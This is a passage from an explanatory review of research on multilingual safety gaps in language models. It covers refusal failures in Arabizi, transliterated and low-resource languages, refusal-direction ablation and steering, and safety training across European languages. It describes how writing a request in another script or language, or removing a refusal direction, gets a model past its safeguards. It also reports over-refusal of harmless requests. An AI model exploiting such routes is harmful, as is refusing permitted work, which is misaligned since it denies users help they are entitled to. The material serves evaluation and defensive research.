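| Hindi in Devanagari | 92.5% | 1.4% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 31.8% | 57.5% | 8.7% | 2.1% |

Bin Safi had a second model check the on-topic answers for specific, usable harmful content. No model gave such content in more than 4.5% of its answers to the rewritten requests. Counting every answer without a refusal as harmful would have given a rate of 75% for Arabizi.

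Another test shows that the models could often read the requests, despite their off-topic answers. Bin Safi gave the models a rewritten request and four possible meanings, and recorded which meaning each model rated most likely. Qwen3 4B chose correctly for 78.5% of the Arabizi requests, compared with 25% expected by chance. Yet it usually did not use the meaning when answering, and refused only 5% of the harmful requests in Arabizi, compared with 94% in Arabic script.

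Models refused more often in 11 of 15 combinations of model and writing form when asked to rewrite the request in the language's usual script and then answer the rewritten version. Gemma 3 4B's refusal rate on Hindi rose from 34% to 86%. The safety training still worked once the model had made the meaning explicit.

The results may not carry over to stronger models. The largest model, Gemma 3 27B, gave specific harmful content most often in Arabizi (Arabic written in Latin letters), at 4.0%, and a model that reads Arabizi better could give more harmful answers. The Hindi test used a formal transliteration scheme called ITRANS, which differs from how people usually text.

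Khullar and colleagues found a similar problem in real messages. They asked models to sort the health messages into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with too little information. A model judge then read the reasoning of one model, Qwen3 32B, to see whether it had understood the messages it got wrong. Qwen3 32B had understood 73% of these messages in Hindi written in Latin letters, but only 26% in Telugu written in Latin letters. The same kind of error can thus have different causes in different languages, and training a model to apply the rule would not fix most of the Telugu errors.

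Misunderstanding can also cause over-refusal. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) tested five open models on 210 harmful and 520 harmless requests in standard Arabic, Egyptian and Levantine Arabic, Arabizi, and Arabic with typing noise. The two dialects generally changed the models' behavior less than Arabizi did. In Arabizi, Llama 3 8B refused 84% of the harmful requests but also 50% of the harmless ones, while Qwen2.5 3B refused 23% and 15%. An auditor who looked only at harmful requests would conclude that Llama handled Arabizi well.

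Further training on translated standard Arabic raised refusals of harmful Arabizi requests for all five models, but three of them still refused fewer than 55%. The Arabizi figures are less certain than the others, because the model judge was right about refusals 77.5% of the time in Arabizi, compared with at least 87.5% in the other forms. Two human annotators agreed on only 75% of the Arabizi answers.

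*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found that how well models understood harmful requests in Haitian Creole depended heavily on the model. When the models did not call a software tool, small open models refused 54% of the time, misunderstood or wrote poor text 37% of the time, and gave harmful answers 3% of the time. Open models with 27 to 31 billion parameters avoided the comprehension failures and refused 97% of the time, but they also gave harmful answers 3% of the time. The closed models always refused.

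### Natural and synthetic messages

Most of these studies used messages that software had written or converted, which may differ from what people write. Reviewers in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* found that many model-written Hindi-English mixtures included Devanagari and that the Bengali-English ones often sounded bookish. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026) warns that model-written dialect text tends to drift towards the standard language. In Zbib and colleagues' test set, reviewers rated 27 of 30 Egyptian requests as natural or mostly natural, but only 22 of 30 in Arabizi.

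Results can depend on who or what writes the test prompts. When Yoo and colleagues replaced human translations with machine ones in their mixed requests, Mistral's unsafe-answer rate fell from 43% to 35%. They suggest that the machine wording was more formal and direct, which made the harm easier to recognise. A model may also refuse to write some prompts. In *Not Safe for All*, the model that converted prompts into dialects refused a disproportionate number of the most graphic ones, which removed them from the test.

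*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) collected prompts for image generators from people at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India, who could write in any language. The researchers ran two text filters on the mixed-language prompts and on their English translations.

| Filter | Flagged only in English | Flagged only when mixed | Flagged in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 2.1% | 1.6% | 3.3% |
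| Perspective API | 5.3% | 5.0% | 15.7% |

Rastogi and colleagues emphasise that ShieldGemma did not flag the mixed versions of about 39% of the prompts it flagged in English. For Perspective API, the figure was about 25%. But almost as many prompts were flagged only in the mixed version, so the total share flagged fell by less than one percentage point for both filters. Natural mixing seems to have made individual verdicts less consistent without making the filters much more lenient overall. The study does not show how a chatbot would respond, and the organisers had encouraged participants to write prompts that sounded harmless.

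Natural messages are more realistic, but they rarely have an exact equivalent in a standard language, which an auditor needs to measure a gap. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) combined natural and synthetic text for Singapore. They started with real unsafe web content, used models to expand it, and had people check the translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. *MrGuard* (2025) used synthetic mixing but combined English with only one other language, because this is closer to how people write. Auditors could also have bilingual speakers write each request as they would text it, then rewrite it in each standard language. This would take longer than automatic conversion, but the same person could check that every version meant the same thing.

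## Why a model answers in one language what it refuses in another

A model may refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in Swahili because it does not detect that the Swahili request is harmful, or because it detects the harm and still does not refuse. In the first case, the developer has to teach the model more about the language. In the second, a small adjustment might be enough to connect what the model already detects to its refusals.

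Researchers can rarely settle the question from a model's answers alone, although Bin Safi's tests of Arabizi pointed to the second explanation for some models. Those who can download a model's weights, the numbers set by training, can also examine its activations, the values it computes as it processes a request. Several groups have done this but disagree about what they found.

### Refusals in 23 languages

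*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) makes the most direct case for the second explanation. It tested three open models from 2024 in 23 languages, grouped into resource tiers by the same Common Crawl cut-offs that Deng and colleagues used. The low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test requests, machine-translated from English.

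| Tier | Harmful refused, Qwen2.5 7B | Harmful refused, Gemma 2 9B | Harmful refused, Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful refused, average | Harmless refused, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 85.6% | 94.5% | 83.5% | 87.9% | 1.1% |
| Medium | 74.4% | 92.5% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 1.7% |
| Low | 28.8% | 70.3% | 32.5% | 43.9% | 9.9% |

Refusal of harmless requests stayed low, so the models were still distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Yoruba accounts for much of the rise in the last row, and without it the low-resource figure is 6.5%. There are also large exceptions within the tiers. Llama refused only 57% of harmful requests in Japanese, a high-resource language, while Gemma refused 86% in Swahili.

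GPT-4o mini, the model used as a judge, counted garbled and irrelevant answers as non-refusals, so the 56% non-refusal rate in low-resource languages doesn't measure how often answers were unsafe. People checked 600 of the judge's labels and agreed with 92.5%. Most errors were answers wrongly counted as refusals, so the true refusal rates are probably a little lower.

### A direction for harm

At each layer, a model turns a request into a long list of numbers (3,584 of them in Qwen2.5 7B). A list of numbers can be treated as a point in space, and similar requests tend to land near each other. Aziz and colleagues took the point for the last token of each request, a token being a word or part of one. They averaged the points for harmful requests, did the same for harmless requests, and drew an arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one. This arrow, scaled to a length of 1, is the harmfulness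 direction:

v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

Here μ is an average activation and the double bars mean length. A request's score is its projection on the direction, which measures how far along the arrow its activation h(x) lies:

s(x) = h(x) · v

Suppose each request's activation has only two numbers, and the average is (5, 4) for harmful requests and (2, 0) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by the length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A request with the activation (4, 3) scores 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. This is closer to the harmful average's score of 6.2 than to the harmless average's 1.2, so the request looks more like a harmful one.

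The researchers calculated one direction for each model from the ten high-resource languages together. To check that this direction was related to refusal, they removed it from the model's activations. Refusals of harmful requests in high-resource languages then fell to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in Gemma and Llama.

### Scores that separate but fall short

They then scored requests in the other languages along the same direction. They measured separation with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 if the scores carry no information and 1 if every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all of them, including languages in which the model rarely refused.

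Harmful requests in low-resource languages nevertheless had lower scores on average than those in high-resource languages. A hypothetical model that refuses any request scoring 5 or more shows how both findings can hold:

| | Harmless scores | Harmful scores | AUC | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Low-resource language | −3, −2, −1, 0 | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 1 | 1 of 4 |

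In both languages, every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one. But in the second language, most of the harmful requests score below the cut-off for refusal. With a cut-off of 1 in that language, the model would refuse all four harmful requests and none of the harmless ones.

If this account is right, raising the scores should bring refusals back. When Aziz and colleagues added increasing amounts of the direction to Qwen's activations, refusals in low-resource languages recovered, although this took a larger amount than in high-resource languages. Qwen still answered some harmful requests.

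Lower scores cannot fully explain the difference, though. If every request in a low-resource language scored lower, the model would also refuse fewer harmless requests, but refusals of these rose from about 1% to 10%. Part of the rise may be answers in which the model apologised for not understanding, which a judge could easily mistake for refusals. The rest suggests that the score is less closely linked to refusal in these languages, or that the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap more.

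### A repair with 32 examples of each kind

Aziz and colleagues based their fix on this explanation. A small classifier labels each request as harmful or harmless using the model's activations along ten directions taken from high-resource languages. The researchers adjusted the classifier for each low-resource language with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. The method changes the model's activations without changing its weights. It adds the harmfulness direction to the activations if the classifier flags a request, and removes that direction otherwise.

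The paper measures selectivity, the percentage of harmful requests refused minus the percentage of harmless requests refused, so a model that refuses everything scores zero. It compares its method with CAST and AdaSteer, two earlier methods that also adjust activations, with both adapted to the same data.

| Method, six low-resource languages | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
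| Unmodified models | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| Aziz and colleagues | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

The fairest comparison is with the unmodified models, because neither baseline improved on them. AdaSteer's 6.8 is also misleadingly low, since it averages about 29 in the same six languages with the training data its developers released. The gain over the unmodified models is still about 20 points, and accuracy on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

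Without any examples from the target language, the method raised selectivity from 15 to 39 in Qwen and from 60 to 76 in Gemma, but lowered it from 27 to 19 in Llama. With 32 target-language examples per class, Llama's selectivity rose to 42. Recognition learned in high-resource languages therefore does not always transfer to a target language without examples from it.

The remaining failures also had different causes in the two models. Of the harmful requests that Gemma still did not refuse, the classifier had missed 94%. Of those that Qwen still did not refuse, the classifier had correctly flagged 68%, but the added push did not produce a refusal. This problem was most extreme for Qwen in Amharic, where the classifier flagged 84% of harmful requests, but more than half of all harmful requests were flagged and still not refused. Some of those answers may have been gibberish, which would reflect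 the model's poor Amharic rather than a safety failure.

### Are refusal directions universal?

The method only works if a refusal direction taken from one group of languages also works in another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) first argued that it does in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They calculated refusal directions in much the same way, but chose the one whose removal most reduced refusals. Removing the English direction sharply reduced refusals in the 13 other languages they tested, and so did removing a German, Chinese or Thai one. They concluded that models share one refusal direction across "safety-aligned" languages, those in which the model already refuses reliably.

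With the English direction added, Gemma refused every harmful request in most languages, but in Yoruba the share it failed to refuse fell only from 58% to 28%. Wang and colleagues favour the first explanation for such failures, because the activations for harmful and harmless requests were less clearly separated outside English. Their own figures fit this explanation poorly, since Llama separated the two kinds of request better in Yoruba (0.32 on their measure) than in German (0.22), yet answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. They attribute Yoruba's higher score to its harmful requests being tightly clustered, which raises the score even when those requests lie close to the harmless ones.

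Results from one low-resource language are weak evidence for a claim about all of them. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (October 2026) repeated the experiment on the larger Qwen2.5 14B and added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table gives the share of harmful requests the model answered without refusing. The last column shows what happened to English requests when Ivanova removed the direction calculated from each language.

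| Language | Unmodified | With the English direction added | English requests, this language's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | not reported | almost 100% |
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% | 93% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% | 6% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% | 33% |

The English direction had a large effect in Bashkir and Tajik but did not bring refusals back to the English level. The Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree, and that directions from languages with very weak refusal do not reliably change refusal anywhere. The second conclusion is slightly too strong for Tajik, since removing its direction raised the Belarusian figure from 25% to 72%.

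One reason to expect this asymmetry is that a refusal direction is hard to estimate in a language where the model hardly ever refuses. Ivanova also found that the Bashkir and Tajik directions aligned best with the English direction at layers other than the one used in the test. The results therefore fit a shared refusal mechanism that requests in Bashkir and Tajik activate only weakly, at least in the one model Ivanova tested. They don't show that these languages have separate refusal mechanisms.

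Studies of individual neurons have found similar results. Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, looked for neurons that responded more to harmful than to harmless requests in all six languages they tested, which ranged from English to Bengali. In two open models, they found that less than 0.2% of the neurons they examined did so. Switching these neurons off raised the average unsafe-answer rate on MultiJail from 16% to 69% in one model and from 27% to 72% in the other, while switching off the same number of random neurons changed little. Because the search kept only neurons common to all six languages, it could not show how much the safety neurons differ between languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) compared each language's safety neurons directly and found that they overlap heavily among high-resource languages and much less for low-resource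 ones.

### The English signal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

The strongest evidence against a shared representation comes from *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. Its researchers built LoDNA, a set of harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, with a literal translation and a localised version of each. Native speakers corrected the translations and wrote the localised versions. For each language, the researchers subtracted the average activation on harmless text from the average on harmful requests, as in the method above but without scaling the result. They then asked how much of the English difference reappeared in the other language:

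retained signal = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%

A value of 100% means that harmful and harmless requests in another language are as far apart along the English direction as they are in English. For literal translations, the value was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in six. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Localising the requests made little difference.

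This does not contradict Aziz and colleagues, because the retained signal measures the size of a gap, while the AUC measures whether scores are in the right order. Suppose harmful requests score 10 points above harmless ones in English and 0.9 points above them in Twi. Only 9% of the signal remains, but if individual Twi scores vary by just a tenth of a point, the AUC is still 1. We would also expect a small retained signal if scores in low-resource languages are squeezed together and pushed below the level that triggers refusal.

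Negative values are harder to reconcile. They mean that harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones, in which case an AUC well above 0.5 would be surprising. The two studies share two models and two languages:

| Model and language | English signal retained (LoDNA) | Harmful requests refused (Aziz and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Swahili | 27.3% | 38.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Swahili | −1.1% | 22.9% |
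| Qwen2.5 7B, Amharic | −1.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Amharic | −7.4% | 9.8% |

For all four pairs, Aziz and colleagues found scores that separated the two kinds of request. Differences in method probably explain the conflict with the LoDNA study, which used one fixed layer for every model. That layer was far from the one Aziz and colleagues chose for Llama, but next to the one they chose for Qwen.

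The harmless text is a more likely cause. Aziz and colleagues translated the same harmless requests into every language, whereas LoDNA used harmless text from unrelated collections, including a set of safety prompts for English and a corpus of translated sentences for Twi. The difference between its harmful and harmless averages therefore also reflects differences in topic and style, which vary by language. This could make the arrows point in different directions even if the model represented harm identically in every language.

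The LoDNA paper describes its evidence as correlational and reports heavy repetition and broken script in many of the answers. These failures are hard to interpret. In one Swahili example, the paper presents an answer from Mistral 7B as proof that the model understood a harmful request and complied anyway, but the note printed with that answer records only limited understanding.

### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

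The choice of harmless text also affects Aziz and colleagues' result. Their harmless requests were ordinary instructions, very unlike requests for help with a crime. A model could score the two kinds differently because of their topic or alarming words, not their harmfulness. Balani and Panda (2026) tested this objection in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, using requests that only look harmful, like asking how to kill a frozen computer program.

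Researchers trained a classifier on a model's activations for English requests and applied it to nine other languages. The easy test used ordinary instructions as the harmless requests, and the hard test took them from XSTest, which pairs harmful requests with similarly worded harmless ones. The figures are AUCs for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Language | Ordinary harmless requests | Harmless lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
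| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

On the easy test, a classifier trained only on English separated the requests in Swahili and Amharic almost perfectly. This supports Aziz and colleagues and adds to the doubt about the negative LoDNA values. The hard test supports their critics, since the average drop was 0.003 in English but 0.276 in the three low-resource languages, and the result in Amharic was barely distinguishable from guessing. A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, showed nearly the same pattern.

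Translation may account for part of the drop. Lookalike requests often depend on an English word with two meanings, and a small translation model like the one Balani and Panda used could pick the violent one. They checked quality by translating the requests back into English, but a word translated in the wrong sense can easily turn back into the original English word, so the check can miss the error. Telugu and Vietnamese provide a good control because their translations scored about the same on this check, yet the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and 0.02 in Vietnamese. The model also did worse in languages it splits into many small tokens, and this splitting explained roughly half of the effect of resource tier.

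Given these results, a repair method that relies on these scores might refuse many innocent Amharic questions that contain alarming words. Aziz and colleagues report that their method refuses 12.7% of harmless requests, but those requests were all ordinary instructions. Their tests on MultiJail and an Indonesian safety set reused harmless requests of the same kind.

"Registering harm" therefore covers at least two abilities. In low-resource languages, small models usually recognize that a request is about something dangerous, but they are much worse at telling whether the person is asking for anything harmful. The title of Aziz and colleagues' paper rules out failures of representation altogether, which the hard test contradicts. The test is consistent with the narrower claim in their text, that a complete absence of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures.

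### Detection and refusal in Sarvam-30B

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) used a stricter comparison from the start. It tested Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model built for Indian languages, on 100 harmful requests, each with a harmless twin, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Ordinary differences in topic should mostly cancel out between twins.

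In the middle layers, the harmfulness directions for the six languages were almost the same. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. *LASA* (2026) also reports a middle layer in which models group requests by meaning rather than by language. But in Sarvam, the gap between the harmful and harmless averages was about 50% larger in English than in any of the other five languages, so the shared signal was stronger in English.

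Kompella and Mahajan then compared Sarvam's refusals with the answers in which it complied. The difference in activations between the two was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction and was largest in the last layers. Detecting harm and refusing were therefore separate steps. When the researchers strengthened the harm signal throughout an answer, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of harmless ones. Strengthening it once, before the answer began, did not change the output.

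Kompella and Mahajan suggest a reason why the second step might fail in one language and not another. Sarvam is a mixture-of-experts model, so it sends each token through a few of its 128 small sub-networks, or experts. In the middle of the model, the experts most associated with harm overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages. By the last layer, the overlap was no greater than chance. The model may therefore use different experts in each language to turn a shared signal of harm into a refusal, and those experts may have had less safety training in some languages. Qwen3-30B-A3B showed the same pattern of overlap, but Kompella and Mahajan did not test whether the pattern causes the gap in refusals.

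This is the best evidence for the second explanation, but it comes from languages the model was designed to handle, so it doesn't show that a model would recognise harm equally well in Amharic or Bashkir. The results of all these experiments are also averages over many requests, so they don't explain why a particular request goes wrong in a particular language, which Zhang and colleagues found happens on MultiJail.

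### What an auditor can infer without the weights

An outside auditor of a closed model can't calculate a harmfulness direction, but refusal rates still carry some information if the auditor includes harmless requests. Signal detection theory offers a simple way to use them. It treats each refusal as a noisy score passing a cut-off, and estimates how far apart the harmful and harmless scores are:

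separation = z(harmful refusal rate) − z(harmless refusal rate)

The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 97.7% becomes 2 and 2.3% becomes −2. Applied to refusal rates from Aziz and colleagues, it gives:

| Model and language | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, English | 97.9% | 2.0% | 4.1 |
| Gemma, Swahili | 86.2% | 1.0% | 3.4 |
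| Llama, English | 92.7% | 0.4% | 4.1 |
| Llama, Swahili | 38.6% | 0.8% | 2.1 |
| Qwen, English | 89.5% | 0.4% | 3.9 |
| Qwen, Amharic | 4.4% | 5.4% | −0.1 |

Gemma separates harmful from harmless requests about as well in Swahili as in English, so most of its extra failures seem to come from a refusal cut-off that is too high for Swahili. Llama's separation in Swahili is lower but still well above zero, so it must detect some sign of harm in many of the Swahili requests it answers. These values are approximate because the method assumes bell-shaped scores with equal spread, and a rate of 0.4% is based on only two answers.

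Qwen responded alike to harmful and harmless requests in Amharic, but its activations separated the two kinds almost perfectly. An auditor therefore can't conclude from similar refusal rates that a model fails to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, though different rates would show that it does. The harmless requests should include some that resemble harmful ones and that native speakers have written or checked. Otherwise, high separation may reflect only a difference in topic.

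Another approach is to ask the model, in a separate conversation, to state the goal of a request in English. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* did this with ten models. Four small open models correctly stated the goal of 99% of the harmful requests written in English, but only 10% to 48% of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Larger open models and closed models did so for 60% to 95% of the requests in the same four languages.

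The researchers also compared these restatements with how often the small models gave harmful answers after reading a web page on the subject. Excluding copyright cases, the rate for requests the models had understood was 68% in English and 71% in the four other languages. For requests they had not understood, the rate was 64% in English and 54% in the other languages, so the apparent improvement in safety came from the models' failure to understand the requests.

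The same study gives some evidence that closed models can understand a harmful request and still fail to refuse it. Four of them, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, received requests with a web address and could choose whether to open the page. They opened it for 39% of harmful requests in English and 73% in Igbo. They opened it for about 95% of harmless requests to summarise the page in both languages, so the increase was not just a general tendency to open more pages in Igbo. Poor understanding is unlikely to explain the whole increase, since closed models could restate most requests in these languages.

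A correct restatement shows that the model can identify the harm when asked about it, but not that it did so while answering. To find that out, an auditor would need access to the model's activations, or would need to ask the developer to run the test, include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and report the scores by language.

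## Safety training in twelve European languages

The most direct way to close a safety gap between languages is to train the model to refuse harmful requests in more of them, although Aziz and colleagues showed that adjusting the model's activations can also help. Collecting good training examples in every language is expensive, so developers need to know how far training in a few languages carries over to the rest.

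*The Language Barrier* describes an early, largely unsuccessful attempt to train Llama 2 7B, a model trained mostly on English text, using safety examples translated into five high-resource and five low-resource languages. The share of on-topic answers that were harmful fell from 77% to 57% in the high-resource languages, but only from 80% to 71% in the low-resource ones. Further training with a reward model raised both figures. In low-resource languages, the reward model picked the better of two answers 49% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers blamed a lack of text in these languages during the model's original training.

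Newer models are trained on more text in more languages. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested how well safety training transfers between languages in the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

### The RefusEU dataset

Their dataset, RefusEU, covers six languages they call high-resource (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and six they call low-resource (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian). The second label is relative, since Czech would count as high-resource under the cut-offs Deng and colleagues used.

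Language models wrote harmful questions in each language, covering 14 categories such as fraud, weapons and hate. Two safety classifiers had to agree that a question was harmful. Each question comes with a refusal and an answer that complies. Each language has 2,889 training questions and 1,400 test questions. The questions match across languages by type of crime and style, but they are not translations of each other, so comparing two training methods in Slovenian is more reliable than comparing Slovenian with German.

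One researcher checked machine translations of 100 items per language. Krasnodębska and colleagues report that every refusal was genuine, but that the complying answer was dangerous in only 57 of the German items and 63 of the French and Latvian ones.

The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected, adjusting its weights to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. It does not need a separate reward model.

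Llama 3.1 already refuses most harmful requests, which would hide much of the effect of new training. The researchers therefore started from public versions from which other people had removed the refusal direction. On average, the 8B version gave unsafe answers to 59% of the test questions and the 70B version to 68%.

This makes the effects of training easier to see, but the model had already had some safety training. Removing one direction may not erase everything a model has learned about harm, so the new training may partly restore an old ability. The removal was also uneven across languages, with the smaller model giving unsafe answers to 75% of the English questions but only 26% of the German ones.

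### English-only and multilingual training

Krasnodębska and colleagues trained each model on four different mixes of languages. The table shows unsafe-answer rates for the 70B model.

| Language | Refusals removed | English only | Six high-resource | All twelve | All but English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| German | 49.8% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
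| Italian | 66.7% | 3.7% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| French | 55.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Spanish | 76.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Portuguese | 74.2% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Polish | 88.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 8.3% |
| Czech | 70.1% | 3.2% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Slovak | 72.1% | 13.5% | 5.8% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Slovenian | 73.3% | 19.8% | 11.1% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Lithuanian | 50.4% | 8.2% | 5.9% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
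| Latvian | 57.3% | 7.5% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 1.8% |

Most of the benefit of English-only training spread to the other languages. In Slovenian, the worst case, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 73% to 20%. But the original Llama 3.1 70B, with its refusals intact, gave unsafe answers to only 7% of the Slovenian questions, so English-only training did not restore the original level of safety there. Training in all twelve languages reduced the rate to 1.5% or less in every language.

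The twelve-language mix contains twelve times as many examples as the English one, so some of its advantage may come from the extra examples instead of the extra languages. A run with 34,668 English pairs would separate the two effects, but the study does not include one. Small differences between mixes may also reflect variation between runs. Polish did worse when the training data included it but not English (8.3%) than when the data covered only the six high-resource languages (0.1%), which is hard to explain any other way.

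### The smaller model's different result

The paper's text describes the twelve-language mix as the safest for both models, but its own figures show this only for the larger one.

| Training mix | Unsafe, 70B | Unsafe, 8B | 8B replies in the user's language, six lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed, no new training | 67.9% | 59.4% | 84% |
| English only | 5.1% | 2.5% | 49% |
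| Six high-resource | 2.9% | 3.2% | 69% |
| All twelve | 0.5% | 3.5% | 70% |
| All but English | 2.0% | 2.1% | 64% |

For the 8B model, English-only training gave a lower unsafe-answer rate than training in all twelve languages. It also made the model stop replying in the user's language about half the time in the lower-resource group. Only 23% of its replies to Slovak prompts were in Slovak. If the model replies in English, it can use the refusals it learned in English, which the test counts as safe. The 70B model nearly always replied in the user's language, so it could not benefit from this. This would explain why the two sizes differ, although the researchers did not test it directly.

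The same pattern appears in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, which gave unsafe answers less than 2% of the time in every language. It nearly always refused in English, whatever the language of the question.

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on one language at a time, using the same number of examples for each. Training in English worked best, with an average unsafe-answer rate of 2.5% across the twelve languages, followed by French at 3.5%. Latvian was the worst, at about 21%. After training in Latvian alone, the model still gave unsafe answers to 35% of the English questions. Even in Latvian, its unsafe-answer rate was slightly higher (8.1%) than after training in English alone (6.2%).

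The researchers conclude that safety training carries over more easily between related languages. Spanish and Portuguese fit this pattern, since training in either left a rate of about 2% in the other. But Lithuanian and Latvian are also related, and training in Lithuanian left a rate of 14% in Latvian, while training in Latvian left 18% in Lithuanian. How well the model already handles a language may matter more than whether it is related to the training language.

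### Why English examples were not enough

The English training questions covered the same 14 categories of harm as the tests in all the other languages, so the 70B model's failures in Slovenian were not caused by an unfamiliar category. Krasnodębska and colleagues do not test what caused them. One possibility is that Slovenian is only weakly linked to English harm signals, as *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reported for four African languages.

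Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, tested a similar explanation by interfering with the model. They first looked for neurons that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary answers. They then linked neurons in neighbouring layers if they tended to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing the first also changed the second. They call these links safety pathways, and some of the English pathways also appeared in other languages.

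Overwriting the activity in these shared pathways raised Qwen3-8B's unsafe-answer rate on MultiJail from 44% to 79%. Overwriting the same number of random pathways had almost no effect. The rise was smaller in Llama 3.1 8B, from 44% to 54%.

Miao and colleagues then retrained only the weights tied to the English pathways, which make up less than 1% of each model. They compared training on English examples alone with training on the same examples plus their translations. AdvBench-x is a translated set of harmful instructions.

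| Model and test | Unsafe after English-only training | Unsafe after multilingual training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, AdvBench-x | 1.16% | 0.19% |
| Gemma 2 9B, MultiJail | 3.87% | 2.29% |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 5.88% | 1.82% |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 23.39% | 8.29% |

The paper calls the first kind of training "HR-only", for high-resource, but English is the only language it puts in that group. It classes even Chinese and Italian as non-high-resource. The 23.39% is therefore evidence only about the limits of English data, not about a mix of several well-resourced languages. It is also unclear how much English-only training changed Qwen's rate on MultiJail, because the paper gives starting rates of 15%, 28% and 44% in different places.

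Both studies find that adding languages helped, at least for the larger Llama model and for Gemma and Qwen. The Gemma and Qwen models that Miao and colleagues trained were small, so the 8B Llama's better results with English-only training do not hold for small models in general.

### Knowledge and harmless tasks

Safety training can damage a model's other abilities. Krasnodębska and colleagues checked for this with Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in many languages. They ran it in nine of their twelve languages, plus Chinese and Korean.

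| Average Global MMLU score | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed | 52.4 | 73.0 |
| English only | 52.4 | 72.9 |
| All twelve | 52.0 | 72.7 |

The largest drop in any language was 0.7 points. However, the test does not cover Slovak, Slovenian or Latvian, and a model can do well on multiple-choice questions and still refuse or mishandle ordinary requests.

Losses were larger in a smaller test, in which the researchers gave the models 50 harmless tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request. A model judge scored the answers for correctness from 1 to 5. Twelve-language training lowered the 70B model's score from 4.0 to 2.6 in Latvian and from 3.7 to 2.7 in Slovenian.

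The mix that did best on safety therefore seems to have made the model noticeably less useful in some of the languages where it was meant to improve safety.

Part of this loss might come from over-refusal, which the study did not measure. Every training question in RefusEU is harmful and every preferred answer is a refusal, so the data includes no examples of questions a model should answer.

### What to re-test after a fix

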